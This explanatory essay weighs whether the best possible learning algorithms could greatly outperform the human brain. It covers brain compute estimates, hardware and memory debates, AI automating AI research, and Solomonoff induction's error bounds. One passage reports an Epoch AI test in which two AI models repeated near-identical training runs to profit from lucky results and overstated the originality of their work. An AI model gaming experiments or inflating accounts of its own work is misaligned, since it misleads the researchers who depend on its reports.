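# Whether optimal learning algorithms could greatly outperform the human brain

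## What is being compared when brains and learning algorithms are ranked

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns experience into changed behaviour or better predictions. The human brain runs one, or perhaps several, which evolution produced. Engineers have written others, which they use to build today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers don't yet know how far the best possible learning algorithm would outperform the brain's, and they have studied the question using learning theory, physics, neuroscience, evolutionary biology and the record of AI.

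Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs loosely resembling brain tissue, in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Training a network means feeding it examples and adjusting those strengths (its parameters) a little at a time until its outputs improve. Running it means using the finished network on a new input. Both take enormous numbers of small arithmetic steps, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Training takes far more computation than running the network once. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP (a one followed by ten zeros) to label a single picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion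 times as much.

The question matters mainly for forecasts of how AI will develop. If the brain is close to a practical limit, AI that reaches human level will have little left to gain from better algorithms, and further progress will have to come from more chips, electricity and data. If the brain is far from the limit, better algorithms could take AI well past human level on existing chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, consider the case where AI systems do the work of improving AI software themselves. Each improvement would help to produce the next, with no need for new factories, and the distance to the limit would cap the total gain. They note that diminishing returns could slow the process much earlier.

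In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell makes a similar argument about hardware. If the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than is practically possible, chips could still improve by roughly that factor after matching it. That would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace of progress, and possibly much less if AI did the engineering. If the brain is already near the limit, chips that match it will have little room left to improve.

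Both arguments treat how good the brain is as evidence of how much further AI can go, but one is about the brain's energy efficiency and the other is about how well it learns. A brain could do well on either measure and poorly on the other. For example, it could waste almost no energy and still learn by a mediocre method.

### Four ways to outperform a brain

Outperforming the brain can mean learning from less data, using fewer operations or less energy to learn, or becoming more capable.

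Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how few elementary operations it needs to get there. The energy a learner uses equals the number of operations it needs divided by the number its hardware performs per joule. Operations per joule is the hardware's energy efficiency, which is a property of the physical device rather than the algorithm. Halving the operations an algorithm needs therefore halves its energy use on any given device, and a more efficient device reduces energy use for any algorithm. Final ability is what the learner can do once it has finished learning, however much data, computation or energy it used. The headroom on any of these measures is the factor by which the best achievable learner would beat the brain, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be the same for all of them.

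AlphaStar, a program DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, appears to have needed less compute than a human brain but far more data. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), where TAI is "transformative AI", meaning AI that would remake the economy, puts its training at about 1e23 FLOP. That is roughly a tenth of Cotra's estimate for one human brain between birth and the age of 32. But the training also took 10,000 human lifetimes' worth of experience. Neither comparison is quite fair, since AlphaStar learned one game and a person of 32 has learned much more. Strictly, data efficiency and compute efficiency are only meaningful for a fixed task and a fixed standard of performance.

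*Brain Efficiency* also lists the space a learner takes up and its speed separately. Speed complicates the comparison because signals in the brain travel, and neurons fire, about a million times more slowly than their counterparts in a computer. A machine that ran the brain's own algorithm on faster parts could finish a childhood's learning in far less time, but it would need the same data and the same number of operations, and it would end up no cleverer. Cannell also lists "software efficiency", which is how well what a brain learns suits the tasks that matter, but he sets it aside. So even if his case about energy is completely right, it leaves the question of final ability open.

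### The ingredients of a learner's performance

How well anything learns depends on its learning algorithm, hardware, priors and data. A prior is what a learner assumes or leans towards before it sees the data. It may come from inheritance, a designer or earlier learning.

Anna and Ben start learning Italian on the same day. After six months, Anna can hold a conversation and Ben can barely order lunch. Anna may have already spoken Spanish, which would give her a better prior. She may have had better data, because a tutor corrected her on the spot while Ben had a phrasebook. She may hear and recall things faster, which is about as close as people come to having better hardware. Or she may learn more from each mistake, and only this would mean she has a better learning algorithm. A test at six months would not distinguish between these explanations.

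Comparing people with machines raises the same problem on a larger scale. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Cotra equates this with about 100 lifetimes of experience at human reading speed, counting a lifetime as 32 years of nonstop reading. Nobody reads that much, so the gap in words is even larger. That gap alone doesn't show how much better the brain's algorithm is, because a child also sees, touches and moves, and a word count leaves that out. Babies may also be born with what Cotra calls "baked-in priors" about faces, the structure of language, the edges of objects and everyday physics. Working out how much of the gap is due to the algorithm requires accounting for all four ingredients at once.

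### The brain in numbers

The brain's main signalling cell is the neuron. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, a neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre to synapses, the junctions with other cells. At each synapse, the pulse can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists summarize the size of this effect as the synapse's weight. Weights change with the past activity of both cells, and these changes are the brain's closest equivalent to the adjustments that train an artificial neural network.

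The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got counts that imply 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure, even though his own group produced the lower counts. The dispute hardly matters for questions about learning, because it concerns a factor of less than two, while other quantities in the comparison are uncertain by factors of thousands.

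Synapses are harder to count. The textbook figure is about 1e14 for the whole brain, but *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) also cites an estimate of 1.5e14 for the neocortex alone, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Published averages range from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron. The round figure of 1e14 is usable but may well be low, since the neocortex is only part of the brain. Carlsmith uses a range of 1e14 to 1e15.

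The human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, the world's largest supercomputer draws more than a million times as much.

The shakiest step is expressing the brain's activity in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), since neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. His plausible range, based mainly on how often spikes cross synapses, runs from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is required. Researchers have little to check these estimates against. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the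 worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

Estimates outside Carlsmith's range still appear. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) estimate 6.24e18 FLOP/s, about 6,000 times his central figure. They simulated idealized spheres of connected neurons, studied their repeating patterns of activity, and scaled up to a whole brain. Their largest simulation had 15,600 neurons, so the extrapolation is very large. It seems safer to read the result as a sign of how uncertain these estimates remain than as a correction to the lower ones.

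Carlsmith's figure is also an estimate of how much compute would be enough, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one such bridge exists. Counting its bricks may show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better design would need. Similarly, 1e15 FLOP/s is roughly the compute needed to do things the brain's way, and a better algorithm might need much less.

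### From a rate to a lifetime of learning

A brain has no separate training phase. It learns while it runs, so a rough total for lifetime learning, meaning what one brain learns from birth to adulthood, is just the rate multiplied by the time. Cotra allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to go from infancy to peak productivity:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Steven Byrnes describes the lifetime anchor as the computation needed to simulate a brain from birth to adulthood. The choice of 32 years, or about a billion seconds, is loose, but counting only 18 years would lower the total by less than half. Running at 20 watts for a billion seconds, the brain uses 2e10 joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. Both totals cover everything the brain does in those years, including keeping the body upright and breathing, and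 nobody knows what share goes to learning.

For scale, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, puts the largest training run known to it, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. That makes 500 lifetimes on the central estimate. The ratio swings widely with the figure chosen for the brain:

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training run |
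|---|---|---|
| 1e13 (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 1e22 | 50,000 |
| 1e15 (his central estimate) | 1e24 | 500 |
| 1e17 (high end of his range) | 1e26 | 5 |
| 6.24e18 (Ma and Guo) | about 6e27 | 0.08 |

In the bottom row the comparison reverses, and a single childhood takes more than ten times as much computation as the training run. The AI side of the ratio is also uncertain. Companies often do not publish these totals, and Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5e26 FLOP, as speculative. Such estimates also go out of date quickly, because the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

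Even if 500 were exactly right, it would not show that the brain's algorithm is 500 times better, because Grok 4 and a person of 32 can do different things, they learned from different data, and the person started with whatever evolution supplied. It is hard to decide whether to count that inheritance as part of the brain's training. Cotra's rough total for the nervous activity of all animals, from the first neurons to modern humans, is 1e41 FLOP, which is 17 orders of magnitude above one lifetime. Most of that is the activity of creatures about as simple as worms, so it is a poor measure of what a human baby inherits, but counting none of it makes the brain's algorithm look better than it is. Cotra doubted that the lifetime figure was a good guide to how much compute training would need. Even assuming it was the right starting point, she guessed that the methods of 2020 would need about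 1,000 times as much, and Byrnes reports that she gave the whole approach a weight of 5%.

### Near the limit, far from it, or in between

Opinion divides into three broad positions. *Brain Efficiency* defends the near-limit view, that the brain is already within about an order of magnitude of the energy limits for a machine of its size, and that AI that matches it will have to work in much the same way. Davidson and colleagues hold the far-from-limit view, that better data and better algorithms could together beat human lifetime learning by 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. The middle view is that the brain's learning algorithm is good, but its priorities and materials leave room for improvement, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and learn with living cells that have to be grown, fed and kept cool.

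## Estimates of how little computation human-level AI might need

Published guesses about the hardware human-level AI would need range from a 1982 home-computer chip to the equivalent of several thousand gaming graphics cards. Almost all are for running a finished system, not training one. The people making them usually start from the brain and try to work out what a computer could leave out.

### Carlsmith's methods

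Carlsmith reached his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s mainly by his "mechanistic method", which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities. Modelling every molecule would take an enormous amount of computation, so the estimate depends on which details the model can leave out. His rule is that a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that got those signals right would match the brain's abilities even without most of the cell's chemistry.

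The main part of the sum is the number of synapses, times how often a spike crosses each one, times the FLOP needed to model the effect of each crossing. Carlsmith takes 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per crossing. The low and high ends are:

1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s

1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

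Two of the four orders of magnitude between these figures come from assuming anywhere from 1 to 100 FLOP each time a spike crosses a synapse. One FLOP is enough if the spike just adds the synapse's weight to a running total in the receiving neuron, while 100 allows for more complicated processing there. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed for learning and other kinds of signalling probably fits within the same range, partly because the processes involved in learning are slow, but he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty.

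Carlsmith used other methods as rough checks. One of them, the functional method, estimates the computation a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about 1e9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 1e10 FLOP/s. He assumes that this task is 1% of the visual cortex's work, that the visual cortex is 1% to 10% of the brain, and that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times the computation. These assumptions give between 1e15 and 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That falls inside the mechanistic range, but Carlsmith describes his inputs here as "very made-up", so the agreement is weak evidence.

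The limit method starts from the physical fact that erasing a bit of information always takes some energy, so an ideal computer doing ordinary arithmetic on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a strict ceiling, because the brain need not erase bits the way computers do. He also mentions a communication method, based on how fast the brain moves information, but he did not vet the estimates others had made with it.

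None of these methods gives a minimum amount of computation, as Carlsmith's bridge comparison implies. He found the arguments for numbers below his range stronger than those for numbers above it, although it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computation is enough than to show that a smaller amount would fail.

Some tasks, such as chess, can be done with far less computation than a human brain uses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano remarked in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than any person. The network in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays at this level, probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that science is similar, and that a mind as clever as a crow but designed for science would beat people at it. Comparing parameters with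 synapses somewhat overstates AlphaZero's efficiency, however. The program runs its network on many positions before each move, so its advantage in operations is smaller than its advantage in size. It also learned from far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

### Yudkowsky's old home computers

The lowest guesses come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. He suggested that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent thought at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with poorer fine motor control. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human engineers could do so on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work. A 286 performs very roughly a million instructions a second, about a billionth of Carlsmith's central figure.

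One objection to Yudkowsky's guess is that a 286 could not process video in real time. Modest video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second delivers about 9 million pixels a second, so even one instruction per pixel would be more than a 286 could execute. This isn't decisive, since a clever program could look at only a few pixels in each frame, or do without sight.

The objection from memory is harder to answer. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes (MB), and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspects that the world is too complicated for anyone to get by on 16 MB of knowledge. A fast machine might work things out again instead of storing them, but a 286 is too slow for that. The objection also applies to Yudkowsky's other guess, a home computer from 1995, because those typically had 8 or 16 MB of memory, although they also had much larger, slower disks. Byrnes knew of no written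 argument for either guess. Without one, the guesses are better read as Yudkowsky's opinion of how inefficient the brain is than as evidence about it.

### Byrnes's single gaming card

Byrnes made his own, much more detailed case in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He required artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave a 75% chance that, a few years after researchers learn how to build such a system, it could run at human speed on a PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090, then a top graphics card for gaming. The median forecast on the website Metaculus was much higher, at 3e17 FLOP/s, or about 3,600 such cards, for an AI that Byrnes thinks could be much less capable.

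Byrnes uses Carlsmith's calculation with lower inputs. He prefers 1e14 synapses to 1e15, and he considers 1 FLOP enough each time a spike crosses a synapse, partly because one model of neurons in the cortex reduces much of their processing to a few logical ANDs and ORs. This gives 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. He treats the higher figure as a very conservative upper bound. For comparison, an RTX 4090 performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s. His synapse count may be slightly low, but correcting it would change little, because he thinks the true requirement is perhaps 100 times smaller than this calculation gives.

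Byrnes offers only analogies for that factor of 100, not a calculation. In one, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It could also simulate a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, tracking thousands of transistors and wires from moment to moment, but this would take vastly longer to give the same answer. He thinks that simulating neurons to get human-level thought would be similarly wasteful, and that programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly.

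In 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's attempt to imitate it perfectly on a PC struggled to keep up at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the console's speed. In the 1990s, looser imitations had already run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs. Accepting a less exact imitation therefore reduced the required clock speed by a factor of about 120, which is close to Byrnes's figure of 100. But even the looser imitations needed about eight times the console's clock speed.

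Whether the same saving is possible for the brain depends on what a synapse does. Carlsmith's low estimate leaves out nearly all of the biology and counts one operation each time a signal crosses a synapse. If thousands of crossings together amount to one useful step of thought, as thousands of switching transistors amount to one multiplication, then one operation per crossing is far more than needed, and Byrnes's factor of 100 is reasonable. If each crossing does about as much useful work as one connection in an artificial neural network, little computation can be saved. Researchers don't know which is closer to the truth, and nobody understands the cortex as well as people understood calculators and consoles before imitating them.

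Despite his low estimate, Byrnes doesn't think the brain's algorithm is far from optimal. When other people propose designs for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or does something better. He estimates that an AI scientist could save about a factor of two by leaving out things it doesn't need, like the sense of smell, and an uncertain amount more because evolution has had little time to adapt brains to science. He expects most of the savings to come from running much the same algorithm on more suitable hardware. For example, he thinks the cerebellum, which holds about half of the brain's neurons, is mostly a workaround for slow nerve signals. His estimate therefore gives little support to the idea that much better learning algorithms exist.

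### Whether memory is the real constraint

A computer also has to store what the AI knows and retrieve it quickly enough. Byrnes estimated, by comparison with GPT-3, that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes (GB) of information. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to 100 GB and that it knows about 100 times as many facts and words as a person, so a person's facts and words would take up 1 GB. He then guessed that this knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB.

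This works out at about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which seems very wasteful. Byrnes suggests that the brain has to store the same information many times. For instance, each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn separately how to detect edges, whereas a program can learn this once and apply it everywhere. Synapses also both store the brain's knowledge and do its calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

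In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of memory savants, but kept his estimate of 75%. The change matters because an RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, which it can read at about 1,000 GB a second. It could go through 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second, but 100 GB would not fit on the card. Byrnes's partial answer is that most of what people know goes unused until something reminds them of it. A PC might therefore keep most of an AI's knowledge in slower storage.

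Jacob Cannell, whose *Brain Efficiency* argues from thermodynamics that the brain is near its physical limits, thinks training such a system would take about 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than arithmetic. A GPU keeps its memory apart from its arithmetic units, and an RTX 4090 can do about 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Synapses hold their information where the calculation happens, so the brain has no such delay. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimates that a model with 1e14 synapses would need to fetch about 1e14 bytes a second, 100 times what one card can manage, so running it would take 100 cards.

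Compression might avoid this, but Cannell replies that compressed information takes more computation to use. Byrnes tested that reply against GPT-3, whose knowledge is more compact than the brain's. He estimated that GPT-3 uses about 3e11 FLOP for something like a single thought, while the language areas of the brain use about 3e12. If so, GPT-3 is more compact and also needs less computation. The commenter redid the calculation, got 8e11 for GPT-3 and between 3e11 and 3e12 for the brain, and concluded that the two were roughly equal. The inputs are too rough to settle the question, and GPT-3 is much less capable than a human mind.

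Cannell and Byrnes disagree mostly about the smallest system that anyone could build, and much less about how much hardware each agent would need. Cannell pictures his 1,000 GPUs running about 1,000 AI agents that share one brain-sized model, so each number fetched from memory can be used for many agents at once. That works out to about one GPU per agent.

Another critic objected that Byrnes had counted the knowledge a brain holds but ignored the spare capacity it needs for learning. Byrnes largely accepted this. He now suggests that a learner keeps track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them, and can discard most of them once learning is over. That would explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and shrinking it than by training a small one. The objection leaves his estimate of the computation needed to run an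 AI mostly intact, but it is a problem for any claim that training would need equally little.

### Training on the same card

Byrnes made that claim two years later, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He guessed that training a human-level AI from scratch would also take something like one gaming card, and about a thousandth of the computation that companies used to train language models in 2022. In a footnote, he says training on a single card might take many months, and that in practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips).

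The arithmetic fits ten H100s better than a single RTX 4090. OpenAI used about 2e25 FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2022, and a thousandth of that is 2e22. An RTX 4090 would need more than seven years to perform that much computation at the speed Byrnes quotes, or perhaps two at lower precision. Ten H100s, at about 1e15 FLOP/s each, would finish in about three weeks.

The claim also assumes an algorithm that needs as little computation to learn as the brain does. Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes had no good explanation for the difference. The brain may have a much better way of learning, or a baby's inherited priors may leave it much less to learn.

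### If a far better algorithm existed, would someone have found it?

Byrnes's estimates assume software that nobody has written. Companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better ways to train AI, so one might expect someone to have found a far better one if it existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years, but he gives some examples of ones that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. These examples are weaker than they seem, because few people were looking for a better suitcase, while thousands are looking for better learning algorithms.

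His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is better. This conjecture about prime numbers dates from 1859 and carried a million-dollar prize, but it was still unproved when he wrote. Byrnes argued that the long failure didn't show that no proof existed, or even that the proof must be complicated. He was right about the first part. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by its model Claude, which did improve a bound on a related problem. In November, 167 years after the hypothesis was proposed, a proof found with the help of AI settled it. But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and there is no similar agreement that a far better learning algorithm exists.

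In his strongest reply, Byrnes points to the brain. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the layers of the cortex work, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does. He concludes that there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that no one has worked out yet. Some critics think AI researchers have already found much of it, citing experiments in which language models and the brain's language areas responded to text in similar ways. Byrnes answers that two quite different algorithms could produce similar responses if they had learned the same task. Even if he is right, the argument shows only that a method as good as the brain's exists, not that a better one is possible.

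To test how well AI systems can search for better training methods, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to match a recent method that people had devised and neither model had seen, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). The usual approach gives a model a single score for each attempt at a problem. Self-distillation also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, so the model learns more from each mistake.

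OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous estimate that ignores how much its method slowed training. Epoch AI put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 2%, and Owen and Bye write that its method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to benefit from lucky results, and both overstated the originality of their work. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method did better but still fell short of it.

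This result is evidence about how hard better algorithms are to find, but only weak evidence about whether they exist. People had already published a better method, and two capable systems missed it after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Epoch AI tested only one method, which was a modest improvement on existing ones, so the result is a poor guide to how hard it would be to find something radically better. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar test in August 2026, and none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method either.

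Byrnes doesn't expect language models to find the missing algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* he wrote that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which limits them to existing human knowledge. Results since then have exceeded that limit. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can break down, previously one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Byrnes has since proposed a different limit, which a single proof doesn't test. He says that language models cannot keep building new concepts on top of their own new concepts for years, as people do.

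He also wrote that language models could not, without human help, carry out large projects such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. This claim has held up better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

His prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine, now looks too low. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, studied their effect on research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing research probably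 accounts for most of the increase. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. If a much better learning algorithm exists, this help should shorten the search for it, even though the models tested so far have done poorly when searching alone.

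## What an ideal learner with unlimited computation could do

One way to find out how good a learning algorithm could be is to assume unlimited computation. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff took this approach in 1964, when he described a predictor that considers every pattern a computer could produce. No computer can run his method, now known as Solomonoff induction, but mathematicians can prove how few errors it would make, which makes it a natural benchmark for data efficiency.

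### Every program is a hypothesis

Solomonoff induction predicts a string of bits (0s and 1s), one bit at a time. The bits can encode any recording of sights or sounds. Each hypothesis is a program that generates a string, written for one fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine. The predictor starts with all possible programs and gives each a starting weight of 2^-n, where n is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight.

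This weight is also the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the same weight another way. Suppose we pad every program with meaningless bits until it is 100 bits long, then treat all the padded programs as equally likely. A 10-bit program has 2^90 padded versions and a 20-bit program has 2^80, so the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight.

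When a new bit arrives, the predictor applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that bit. A program that ruled the bit out gets a weight of zero. The predictor then predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

The table shows this for four hypotheses and the string 1, 1, 0. The program lengths are invented, and the weights are in sixty-fourths.

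| Hypothesis | Length (bits) | Starting weight | After 1 | After 1, 1 | After 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 0 repeating | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin flips | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0 repeating | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the next bit is 1 | | 93% | 68% | 87% | 90% |

After two 1s, the predictor assigns an 87% probability to a third, because "all 1s" is the simplest hypothesis left. The 0 eliminates that hypothesis, leaving the longest program with 80% of the remaining weight. If the pattern continues for three more bits, that program's share rises to 97%.

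### Why the total error is limited

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictor's errors have a finite total, however long the string. The error at each step is the difference between the probability the predictor gives to a 1 and the true probability. If K is the description length of the true process, meaning the length of the shortest program for it, then:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

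Rathmanner and Hutter's version lacks the division by two, because they add up the errors on both possible bits.

A second version uses log loss, which measures how surprising each bit was. The log loss is 1 bit if the predictor gave the observed bit a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if it gave a probability of 1/8. Over any string, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of the true process by at most K bits.

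*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) proves the log-loss version in one line. The true process is among the hypotheses, with a weight of at least 2^-K, so the predictor gives any string at least 2^-K times the probability that the true process gives it. Taking logarithms turns that factor into at most K bits of extra log loss. The squared-error version follows because the squared error at any step is at most half the expected extra log loss, measured in natural logarithms. The ln 2 comes from converting bits to natural logarithms.

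In the example, if the true process is "1, 1, 0 repeating", K is 6, so the theorem limits the total squared error to 2.1 and the total log loss to 6 bits. The actual totals are about 0.9 and 3.9 bits, and most of each comes from the surprise at the third bit.

The proof requires the true program to have some starting weight, but the reason for that weight doesn't matter. The predictor is reliable because it gives some weight to every program. Sterkenburg concludes that the theorem is poor support for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

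### A thousand bits and a billion bits

If the true process has no randomness, each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit of log loss, so the predictor makes at most K wrong guesses in total, where K is the length of the process's description in bits. A process with a 1,000-bit description, about as long as two lines of text, allows at most 1,000 wrong guesses and a total squared error of 347. Random guessing would produce about half a million wrong guesses in the first million bits. The bound holds even though the predictor gets no hint about what kind of pattern to expect.

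The same theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for a model of the everyday world. If the shortest adequate description takes 1e9 bits (125 megabytes), the theorem allows a billion wrong guesses, or one every second for 32 years. With Byrnes's estimate that an adult brain stores up to 10 gigabytes, the limit would rise to 80 a second over the same period, so a learner could stay within it and still be useless for a lifetime.

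This is only an upper limit, and the predictor may make far fewer errors. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives the example of a picture with a description length of a million bits, shown over and over. The theorem allows a million errors, but anyone who has seen the picture once or twice expects to see it again. Hutter's bound on future errors shrinks as the picture becomes known, because it depends on how much of the description the data have not yet revealed. Data can also arrive quickly. Uncompressed video contains hundreds of millions of bits a second, so a learner could in principle make its billion errors within minutes and then predict well.

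The theorem doesn't determine when the errors will occur, however. A process can look simple for years and then change. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the predictor's confidence approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function, even on a simple string. One consequence is that, after a long run of 1s, the predictor gives a 0 more probability when the number of 1s so far is easy to describe. In Hutter's example, it would give a higher probability to the sun not rising on day 2^20 than on a nearby day with no such short description.

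The total also depends on the whole stream having a short description, while real observations are often orderly in some places and messy in others. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) studied patterns that fix only some of the bits, such as a string in which every second bit repeats the one before. They proved that for some of these patterns, the errors on the fixed bits add up without limit. The squared errors have a finite total, but the bound on that total grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. This result matters when the rest of the stream is complicated as well. If the other bits are just coin flips, the original theorem still applies, because "this pattern plus coin flips" is itself a short description.

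### Physics from three frames of video

Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion from the same ideal in his 2008 essay "That Alien Message". In its story, stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After about seven weeks, humanity has received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture from another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later, and more follow. A civilization full of Einsteins studies each picture in the years between, and works out much of the other universe's physics from a handful of them. The senders live much more slowly and never notice how much people have learned. Yudkowsky argues that a fast AI could have the same advantage over us.

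He then claims that a superintelligence in our own universe, watching a falling apple through a webcam, would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's simpler theory, but it would be taking Einstein's seriously.

One frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 7.4 million bits, while a program for the equations of general relativity might need only a few thousand. As Yudkowsky notes, each bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so a few thousand well-chosen bits could pick out the right theory. The frame has more than enough bits, but most of them describe the apple's skin and the light in the room, and a bit is evidence about gravity only if it would be different under a different law of gravity.

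A computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked through what the frames would show. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can reveal acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple falls about a centimetre further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, and a webcam could detect that difference. Later frames mostly confirm what the early ones showed.

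The frames don't show that masses attract each other. Two apples in the same shot fall side by side without visibly moving closer. titotal calculates that apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2e-12 newtons. In ten seconds that would move each apple by about a nanometre, and a gentle breeze pushes roughly ten billion times harder. The frames also can't show how gravity weakens with distance, or rule out that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still, because near the Earth's surface their predictions differ by only about one part in a billion. Over three frames, that is a difference of less than a tenth of the width of an atom.

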